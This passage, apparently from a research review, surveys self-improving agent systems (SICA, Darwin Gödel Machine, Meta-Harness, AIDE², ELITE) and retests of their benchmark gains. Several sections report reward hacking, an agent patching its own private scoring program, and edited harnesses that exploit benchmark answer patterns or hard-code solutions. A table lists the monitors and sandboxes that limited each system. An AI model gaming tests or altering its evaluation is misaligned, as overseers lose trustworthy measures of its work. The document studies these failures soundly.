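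This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose agents also gained about 14 points on AppWorld when they were given each test task once, with no practice beforehand. The difference is probably due to the tasks. AppWorld's designers built each scenario in several variants from the same template, so an agent that learns from one variant may soon meet another. Hu likewise notes that AppWorld's related tasks and recurring interfaces favour reusing experience. Work on a single code base may be similar, since an agent there keeps using the same functions and tests.

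To find out why agents failed on Toolathlon, Hu built an automated audit and applied it to 74 tasks that they often failed. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that reflected on its low score would have been trying to learn from a mistake that the audit found no evidence of. Because Hu selected the tasks for their failures, the audit doesn't show how many Toolathlon tasks are faulty overall.

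### More room for lessons

A long context window lets an agent keep every lesson instead of deciding which to delete. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents should keep them all, because a model can pick out the relevant parts by itself. Agrawal and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their experiments, in which higher-scoring optimizers tended to write shorter prompts.

The two groups mostly studied different kinds of task. GEPA's largest gain was on HotpotQA, where Zhang and colleagues agree that a few general instructions often work better than a long text. A set of 139 financial labels, by contrast, has many special cases that no general rule covers. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) supports this explanation. Its model also revises its method for building the prompt, and the resulting prompts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

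Bethina, Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Retrieval over ACE Playbooks*, tested how much of a long playbook an agent needs. Theirs had grown to about 174,000 tokens and raised accuracy from 74.3% to 80.1%. With only the 20 entries most similar to the task at hand, about 2,500 tokens in all, accuracy was 78.0%. Less than 2% of the text therefore provided nearly two thirds of the gain. (They attribute the first two scores to AppWorld in one place and to FiNER in another, so the benchmark is uncertain.)

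At the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier, cached input for a hundred steps costs about $17 with the full playbook and about 25 cents with the selection. The full playbook is worth the extra money only if the last 2 points matter.

Selecting entries can do more harm on difficult tasks. In a second experiment, on AppWorld, Bethina and colleagues had a model search the playbook with code and pick 50 entries for each task. With a rough playbook from one pass through the training tasks, selection raised success on the hardest tasks from 36.5% to 44.4%. With a better playbook from two passes, it lowered success from 52.4% to 33.3%. These percentages correspond to 63 tasks, so the gain is five tasks, which may be chance, and the loss is twelve.

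The better playbook was also the smaller one. Useful advice seems to get lost in a long list when much of the list is poor, and a well-edited list contains rare cases that a search by task description can miss. Hu saw a similar effect with a smaller model. When the component that edited the playbook kept its own notes, the playbook grew much larger and the model's results got worse.

Irrelevant text can lower a model's performance even in a very short prompt. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-sounding additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the score from 76% to 10%. Most of the time, the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A deliberate search for harmful text will find worse cases than an agent would write by accident.

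None of these systems comes close to filling a current context window. The 174,000-token playbook would fill about a sixth of a million-token window. ACE's Reflector received an average of 29,000 tokens per attempt on AppWorld. About 34 inputs of that size would fit in a million-token window, but ACE reflects on one task at a time and GEPA on a small batch. Reading dozens of attempts together might reveal that the same broken test explains several failures, or that the same lesson precedes most of them. None of these experiments tests this or compares the same system with a small and a large window.

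## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

A better prompt can tell an agent to change one line instead of rewriting a whole file, but the agent also needs a tool that can change one line. An agent that edits its own harness code can write that tool. It can also introduce a bug that stops it from working, so every such system needs a rule for which versions to keep. Most of these rules use results from test tasks, but the newest system described here uses no task results while it edits.

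### SICA

Robeyns and colleagues call their agent SICA, for "self-improving coding agent". It can edit all of its Python code, and in each round the best version so far edits a copy of itself. The main run had 15 rounds, used mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about $7,000.

| Version | File editing (%) | Finding definitions (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
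|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 82 | 35 | 17 | 65 | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 9 | 88 | 40 | 47 | 61 | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 13 | 86 | 40 | 27 | 61 | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 67 | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | 91 | 40 | 51 | 71 | $1.70 | 115 s |

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 17% to 53%. With 50 tasks, the standard error of one score is 5 to 7 points, so chance can't explain most of the increase. But the best version was picked partly by its score on these same tasks, so that score is probably a little too high. Version 13 solved far fewer tasks than version 12, which had reached 44%, but the next round could start from a better version in the archive.

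Part of SICA's gain depends on the time limit. SICA stopped each attempt after five minutes and halved the utility of any that ran out of time. Robeyns and colleagues say that the limit may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. An agent with an hour for each task would probably gain less from the same edits.

In a second experiment, the agent had to improve at competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and it made little progress. OpenAI's o3-mini model scores 87% and 79% on these two sets by itself, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent passed the question to a sub-agent that used o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids SICA added may have interrupted reasoning that the model already did well. A harness seems to help most when the task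 requires tools.

The agent also had trouble generating good edits. Its first ideas strongly influenced the later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as an elaborate way of caching open files, tended to produce variations on it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Building only on the best version can rule out useful combinations. For example, a new search tool might lower the score until a later edit teaches the agent when to use it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore let weaker versions have descendants too. Their system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test tasks and repeats four steps:

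1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The chance of being picked rises with a version's score and falls with the number of working descendants it already has. A version that solves 40% of its tasks and has one descendant is therefore a likelier choice than one that solves 50% and has five.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose one new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
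3. Test the new version on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two gets another 140.
4. Add every version that runs and can still edit code to the archive, whatever its score.

The starting agent had only a command line and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20%. A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225. If the agent's results on those 50 tasks were the same in both evaluations, it solved about 29% of the other 175, twice the starting rate.

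Several edits let the agent view a range of lines in a file and replace a quoted passage, much like the changes SICA had made. Other edits made it attempt a task several times, take its previous attempts into account and use another model to pick the best solution. Repeated attempts cost more, so the agent's improvement at equal cost would be smaller than the total gain.

Two comparisons test the design. In the first, the starting agent made all the edits, and the gains came early and then tapered off. In the second, each version could build only on the latest one, and a bad edit made later improvements harder. The best agent on SWE-bench descends from two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended its lineage before it emerged.

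The new code also helped models that hadn't been used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best version solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting score, but the agent developed on Polyglot brought a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

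The system couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues also report a case of reward hacking.

### Meta-Harness

An editor can learn more from the complete record of a failed run than from its score, but these records soon become too long for any context window. In the largest experiment in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), testing a single harness produced up to 10 million tokens of records, enough to fill ten context windows of a million tokens each. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses.

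Their system therefore stores the history on disk. Each harness gets its own directory with its source code, its scores and a record of every prompt, tool call and answer. The editor is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, with brief instructions on where to find these files and which ones it may change. It searches the files with `grep` and opens the ones it selects. If a harness has done badly, the editor can look up the failed tasks, read the model's input for each, and compare the code with that of a version that solved them. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round and consulted more than 20 earlier harnesses each time. The editor then writes new harnesses, and the system tests them and adds the results to the files.

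Lee and colleagues tested whether the full records matter by limiting what the editor could read. The task was text classification, where the harness selects the labelled examples and notes to show the model.

| What the editor could read | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and summaries of the runs | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

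The model-written summaries made almost no difference to the median. This fits Sam-Bodden's finding that summaries of source code leave out most of what a model needs to answer detailed questions. An agent that edits harnesses should therefore keep the original records and search them, even if it also has summaries. The experiment doesn't show whether reading the records selectively works better than loading them into a large window. Text classification produces the smallest records of the three kinds of task, so a million-token window might have held many of them.

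On separate test data, the best text-classification harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the system that collects lessons in a playbook. It added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, while ACE added 50,800. The gain came from predicting criminal charges (45%, compared with 29% for ACE) and diagnosing diseases (87%, compared with 78%). On a chemistry task, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE. In mathematics, one discovered harness raised the accuracy of five models not used in the search by an average of 4.7 points. Another harness ranked first among agents using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks.

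In Meta-Harness, Claude Code rewrites harnesses for other models and never its own, so this is not self-editing in the strict sense, and improving a text classifier doesn't make Claude Code a better editor. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough to navigate the files on their own.

### AIDE²

In September 2026, the company Weco AI published the most detailed of these experiments in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AIDE², improves an agent that improves other code. The agent receives a program and a measure of the program's performance, such as the accuracy of the model the program trains, and tries one change after another until its budget runs out.

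The starting agent arranges its attempts in a tree. It can draft a new solution, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and it always builds on the attempt with the highest score. A second, outer agent rewrites the starting agent's code. In the main run, the outer agent was Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents being tested ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

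Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. It doesn't qualify by the standard that Robeyns and colleagues applied to Automated Design of Agentic Systems, because the outer agent was improving another agent and stayed the same itself for the whole run.

#### The grade

Every version worked on the same tasks from three areas: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Each task had a fixed dollar budget that covered both the model's tokens and running its solutions, so an edit couldn't raise the score simply by increasing spending.

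While working on a task, the agent saw only a public score. It then submitted one solution, and a separate program scored that solution on data the agent had never seen. The version's grade was the average of these private scores over T tasks:

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here rₜ is the private score on task t, averaged over several runs. The system kept a rewrite only if its grade was higher than the best so far. Of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to get a grade, about a quarter had higher public scores than the current best. A system without private data might have accepted them.

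In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. Two further runs also made progress, with two and four rewrites accepted.

The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the rewrites may have been accepted by luck. They acknowledge that such an error can misdirect the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on it. Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the grade.

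#### What the rewrites changed

The final version chooses its next step differently. It labels each solution with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". Most of the time, it picks a strategy with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form selects the one with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of steps so far and nⱼ is the number that used strategy j. Suppose one strategy has an average of 0.70 after 20 steps and another has 0.65 after four. The first gets 0.70 + 0.56 = 1.26 and the second gets 0.65 + 1.26 = 1.91, so the agent tries the second one again. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution found so far and continues it under a different strategy. The starting agent had no such rule, and in one example nearly all its solutions descended from a single draft.

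The other large change shortened the prompts. When drafting or improving a solution, the starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each new prompt. The final version includes only a short summary of the original program and the recent attempts. If at least 15% of the attempts have crashed, it also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on one benchmark and about 40 to 50 times smaller on three others. Since each call costs less, a fixed budget can pay for more attempts.

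The starting agent also crashed whenever its history exceeded the model's context window, which ended five runs on one benchmark and 48 in a later experiment with a larger budget. A larger window would have postponed these crashes, but the search prevented them by finding shorter prompts that used less of the window. This is consistent with Meta-Harness, where the editor benefited from access to full records but read only some of them.

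A smaller edit affected the scoring. The private scoring program for one task marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. However, the patch also shows that the agent's code could affect the private score, and the repair may account for some of the rise in the grade.

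Some of the new code appears to do nothing. One rule lowers scores that are far above the typical top score, to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed their test runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent submitted. They describe the discovered agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which parts produce the gains. Code like this may well make later changes harder, which the grade doesn't measure.

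The rejected ideas included separate populations of solutions that exchange members, tournaments judged by a language model, and majority votes. The system tried various ways of combining several answers but kept none. According to the outer agent's analyses, the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more attempts.

#### Tests on other tasks

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search. ALE-Bench contains optimisation contest problems, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains machine-learning research code. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, involved improving a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used in the search. In the table, each score is followed by its standard error.

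| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the improvement isn't limited to the tasks that guided the search. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-built agent is a weak baseline there because it scored no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about as large as the standard errors or smaller.

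Each agent had three runs on a single task, WeatherBench 2. The final agent and the version from step 47 found similar changes to the weather model in every run, while the other two agents found a comparable solution at most once. The result is encouraging because the task is so different from those in the search, but one task can't establish how often similar results would occur on other tasks.

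The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly improved performance only on ALE-Bench, so most of the general improvement had come by step 47.

The benefit also depends on the model and the task. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1858, higher than the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the starting harness (1796). On MLE-Bench, however, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well in either harness.

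#### Less reward hacking

An agent that gets better at raising scores might also get better at raising them in unintended ways. The researchers tested this on kernels, small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The agent tried to make each kernel run faster in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a network. They counted the result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed gain.

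By this measure, the starting agent hacked 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network, the version from step 47 and the human-built agent each hacked 39%, and the final version hacked 32%. The fall from 55% to 32% corresponds to nine combinations, or about two standard errors if the combinations are independent. The final version hacked only about three fewer combinations than the human-built agent, a difference that could easily be chance.

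The definition includes kernels that work badly outside the test, even if there was no intention to cheat. The drop could therefore mean that the final agent writes more robust code. Its prompts include an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise, because a private test will score them. That instruction may explain the drop, but the experiment doesn't show which rewrite caused it.

#### Whether the new agent is a better editor

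For improvements to compound, a discovered agent has to be better than its predecessor at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using the version from step 47 as the outer agent. They ran three 50-step searches with this version and three with the human-built agent, all starting from the same code.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as the editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. But the results varied so much between runs that the researchers consider the test inconclusive. The discovered agent can do the editing without an obvious loss of quality, but the test doesn't show that it had become better at making improvements.

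### ELITE

Testing every new version takes most of the computing in these systems. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could manage without the tests. Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine, is one of the co-authors. Their system, ELITE, has the model judge edits by reading the code:

1. The model reads the harness's current source code and a short history of earlier edits. It then describes seven separate weaknesses and a fix for each.
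2. The agent implements each fix in its own copy of the current harness.
3. A conventional program checks whether each copy compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
4. The agent reviews brief descriptions of the valid copies, reads one to three of them in full and writes a new harness that combines the compatible fixes.
5. Another program checks that the combined harness can call its tools in the right order and stop when it should. If a check fails, the old harness stays.

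The harness is small enough that the first step includes its code in a single prompt, but the fourth step again relies on selective reading. The system never receives information about how well a version solves programming tasks.

One run gives an example of what such reading can find. Partway through, the current harness still didn't report a command's exit code, the number that indicates success or failure, and it could stall on long outputs. One copy added the exit code, and another changed how the harness read outputs. When the researchers tested both with a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the first copy stalled and the second returned the text without the exit code. A harness that combined the two changes returned both the text and the exit code.

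Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that use task scores, the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The successor rates a version of an agent by how well its descendants do, because a mediocre version can lead to excellent ones. All three systems began with the same simple agent, and each ran three times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last three rows of the table show results for altered versions of ELITE.

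| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks (%) | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, keeping the copy with the best task score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE, one fix at a time | 81.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
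| ELITE without validity checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE came within 3 points of the two score-guided systems. Those systems had used the same 60 tasks to guide their search, so their scores there aren't held-out results. On the other two benchmarks, which no system had used, only ELITE improved much. Selecting by score also gave the altered version of ELITE its highest result on SWE-bench Pro and a lower one on Polyglot. This suggests that score-guided edits partly fitted the tasks used to choose them.

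The evidence for this is limited. ELITE's 9-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to only four or five tasks, and most of the altered versions were run only once. The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine also differs from the original experiment, where the agent developed on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot. That agent started from 14%, so it had much more room to improve.

ELITE used much less computing than two older systems. Its search with DeepSeek cost about $8 and took 4.9 hours, compared with $45 and 43 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 and 16 hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The older systems each ran about 800 test tasks during the search, while ELITE ran none. The times depend partly on how many jobs each system ran at once, and the researchers didn't give the three systems equal computing.

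When Ren and colleagues removed the validity checks, the gain on SWE-bench Pro disappeared and the other two scores fell far below the starting agent's. A model that reads code well can evidently still produce a harness that doesn't work. A single broken harness can damage every version that follows it, so the checks can matter even though they caught few faults in one run that the researchers examined closely. In that run, the checks rejected seven of 48 copies, six by mistake, and two of seven combined harnesses.

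Most of the improvement in that run came from the first accepted edit, which raised the score from 60% to 81.7%. The next four added 5 points in total, though the score temporarily fell twice. The starting agent had obvious gaps, such as an editing tool that could only replace whole files, and a capable model can recognise these without test results. A less obvious weakness might appear only when the agent attempts real tasks.

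ELITE also improved a harness that people already use. Starting from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%, and the scores on the other two benchmarks by 8 and 6 points. This was a single run, but it suggests that reading the code can lead to improvements beyond fixing a deliberately simple agent.

### What people supplied

All of these systems made edits without a person approving each one. People still decided what counted as an improvement, usually by choosing the test tasks and writing the rule for comparing versions. ELITE needed no tasks for its search, but people wrote its checks and the instructions for proposing and combining edits. The table applies the four earlier questions about human guidance to each system. The entries for the Huxley-Gödel Machine describe its use in the comparison by Ren and colleagues.

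| System | Who set the goal? | Who supplied the tests? | What decided which versions to keep or build on? | What limited runs that went wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Researchers defined improvement; the agent chose each edit | Researchers, from two public benchmarks and two sets of their own | A fixed formula for score, cost and time | A second model watched the agent; five-minute limit per problem |
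| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers chose the benchmark; the agent proposed features from its logs | Developers of public benchmarks | The archive kept every working version; a fixed rule picked parents | Isolated environment, time limits and monitoring by researchers |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Researchers chose the benchmark | Developers of a public benchmark | A fixed rule based on the results of descendants | One-hour limit per edit and per test |
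| Meta-Harness | Researchers chose the tasks and wrote brief instructions | Researchers, mostly from public datasets | Scores, and in some cases the amount of text used | A check before each test; fixed number of rounds |
| AIDE² | Researchers defined the grade; the outer agent chose each edit | Researchers, with private data for the grade | The highest private grade | Fixed budget per task |
| ELITE | Researchers asked for better coding ability; the model chose the weaknesses | Researchers wrote the validity checks; no test tasks during the search | The model combined fixes; a program checked the result | Isolated environment; 30-minute limit per edit |

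## Retests of the gains with equal budgets and new tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that researchers hadn't compared self-edited harnesses with the simpler method of spending the same number of attempts on the tasks themselves, and had often tuned a harness on the same tasks they used to score it. The second objection applies to only some of the experiments described so far. Meta-Harness, for example, had separate test data for text classification.

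### Trying again at equal cost

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a damaged database. All methods started from the same minimal harness, whose only tool runs shell commands, and made five attempts at each task:

- *Parallel attempts*: the agent makes five independent attempts and submits one.
- *Successive attempts*: each attempt starts with a summary of the previous one.
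- *Shared harness editing*: after each round of attempts at all the tasks, the model rewrites one harness that serves them all. For this, the researchers used a published system, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), and switched off the part that looks up harnesses other people have tuned for the benchmark.
- *Per-task harness editing*: the model rewrites a separate harness for each task.

The researchers ran every method without tests and again with the benchmark's own tests, which were used to guide the revisions and select the final answer. The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

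| Method (% solved) | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Successive attempts | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Shared harness editing | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task harness editing | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, shared harness editing ended slightly below the starting harness, while parallel attempts gained 4 points. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the starting harness scored 59.4% in one measurement with GPT-5.4 mini and 56.9% in another.

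When tests are available, parallel attempts are a demanding comparison, so the gap between 69.7% and 82.0% is less decisive than it looks. The same tests are used to pick the answer and to grade it. The method therefore gets full credit if any of its five attempts is right, which is why its pass@1 and pass@5 are identical. The pass@1 score for shared editing is measured without choosing between attempts. In practice, someone who needs a database repaired rarely has a hidden test to check the result.

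The pass@5 column is fairer because both sides get five attempts and full use of the tests. Shared editing still trails by 3 points, but nearly all of that comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% with editing and 74.1% without. The other two, larger models averaged almost the same either way, so rewriting the harness between attempts didn't hurt them or help them solve more tasks than plain repetition.

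The search for a shared harness needs to happen only once, an advantage that this comparison leaves out. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 attempts. Parallel attempts add four extra attempts to every future task, so they reach the same total after about 111 tasks. Beyond that point, a harness that kept its gain on new tasks would need fewer attempts overall.

Wang and colleagues edited the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after editing. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A test on 34 tasks could miss a real gain of a few points, but ten rounds of editing with Opus 4.6 didn't produce one either.

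Other models may need a longer search. *Evo-Bench* (2026) reports that the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept rising as the time for editing harnesses grew from 24 to 48 hours. The extra editing time helped, but using those hours for repeated attempts might have raised the scores more.

The edits suggest why the gains on Terminal-Bench were so small. According to Wang and colleagues, most of them recorded a fix for a particular task. For one task that involved building a compiler, the per-task harness included a note on which version of another program to install first. That note saves time only on later attempts at the same task. A harness may also have little room to help on this benchmark, because a command line is enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

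### Games with detailed feedback

Harness editing did much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the agent has to work out the rules and even the goal by playing. The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human:

score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets only a quarter of a point.

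Wang and colleagues gave the agent 2,000 actions per game and started from VISTA, a carefully engineered harness for visual games, with its memory switched off. One version of the agent kept this harness fixed and learned only by continuing to play, while the other could also write itself notes, instructions and tools during the game. Over the 25 public games, harness editing raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, an improvement of about 80% for each. With notes alone, the averages were 59.3 and 25.9, so more than half of the gain came from the other additions.

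Most of those additions were tools. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misread their size and couldn't compare them reliably without a tool. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

A game shows the effect of each action immediately, so the agent can quickly tell whether a new tool works. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, reports only whether the finished task passed. The games were also unfamiliar and hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

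The experiment behind the 80% figure doesn't show that any harness would help outside the game the agent wrote it for. The equal budget also counted only actions in the game, not the roughly 130 times per game that Opus 4.8 ran its own tools, so the two versions didn't necessarily use the same amount of computation. On EdgeBench, a set of strategy and adventure games with a limit of 12 hours of running time, per-task harness editing improved the average score by 13% with Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4. A time limit is closer to a limit on total computation, but the games were different too, so the budget may not explain the smaller gain.

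### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

Testing on new tasks answers the second objection only if the new tasks don't share a flaw with the old ones. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for editing, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was right all 21 times. Three harness-editing systems, including Meta-Harness and AHE, detected this pattern and added a rule for picking that option.

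The same option appeared in the held-out questions. With the edited harness, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the option and 22 of the 71 that didn't. Its held-out score rose, although the new rule had nothing to do with mathematics.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program for the same small model. The program listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and gave fixed steps for heating, cooling and cleaning them. It never called the language model, yet it solved every task used in the search. The edited harnesses for ALFWorld were also nearly perfect on new tasks, including types of chore that the researchers had kept out of the search. Ding and colleagues suspect that the editor, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote prior knowledge of the benchmark into the program.

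They propose dividing a gain into three parts. They first give the starting harness as much computing as the edited one uses, for example through repeated attempts, and attribute the resulting improvement to extra computing. Then they disable every shortcut they can find in the edited harness and count the drop in its score as overfitting. The remainder is an upper bound on general improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

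Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and editing system, 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the tasks used for editing. On average, 54% of that gain was overfitting and 14% came from extra computing, which leaves at most 32% for general improvement. The shares varied widely between benchmarks. Overfitting dominated on ALFWorld and LiveMath, and extra computing mattered most on a test of creative associations.

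The gains held up best on SWE-bench Verified, where 54 to 100% of each gain remained after Ding and colleagues subtracted the effects of shortcuts and extra computing. But a large remainder doesn't guarantee improvement on new tasks. For two of the models, they found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computing, so they counted the whole gain as remainder. Yet both edited harnesses did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. Those gains may have been luck, or the edits may have suited the search tasks in some less visible way.

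Using separate tasks to choose the final harness raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 experiments with Meta-Harness and lowered it in the other 6. On SWE-bench, the average rise was 8.5 points.

The division depends on what people count as a shortcut. An AI agent follows written instructions to look for shortcuts, and a person checks its proposals. A fixed program that never calls a model might be an excellent result for somebody who just wants those household chores done, but it is poor evidence that an agent has become better at new work.

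### More frequent successes or new ones

Suppose the gain is real and the tasks are new. An edited harness may then make the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve now and then, or it may let the agent solve tasks that it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect *elicitation* and the second *expansion*. They tell them apart by running each harness on the same tasks 64 or 128 times. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

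1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Averaging this over all the tasks gives pass@k.

If an agent solves a task in 2 of 64 runs, the task counts as 3% solved in pass@1, 24% solved in pass@8, and fully solved in pass@64. An edit that makes the agent succeed every time raises the task's pass@1 from 3% to 100% but leaves its pass@64 unchanged. An improvement that consists entirely of elicitation therefore disappears as k grows.

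Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the editor, to improve a harness for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. They compared the small model in the improved harness with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the starting harness. One benchmark was LawBench, where the model predicts the charges in 100 criminal cases. The last column of the table is pass@1 divided by pass@64.

| System (%) | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | Average success rate on cases solved at least once |
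|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | 18.9 | 42.2 | 53 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, edited harness | 44.0 | 52.6 | 56 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness | 28.0 | – | 60 | 47 |

With one attempt per case, the small model with the edited harness leads the larger model by 16 points. The larger model overtakes it at 11 attempts and is 4 points ahead at 64. With that many attempts, the larger model solves more cases at least once, but much less reliably.

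Most of the small model's improvement was elicitation, meaning that it more reliably solved cases it could already solve. With the starting harness, the model had solved 53 cases at least once. With the edited harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others. The 49 cases solved with both harnesses account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1.

The 4-point deficit is four cases, which could be chance. Pass@64 also depends partly on how much the attempts differ from one another. The starting harness draws a new selection of solved examples for every attempt, and the edited one rebuilds its notes each time. When the researchers kept those notes fixed, the edited harness's pass@64 fell from 56% to 53%.

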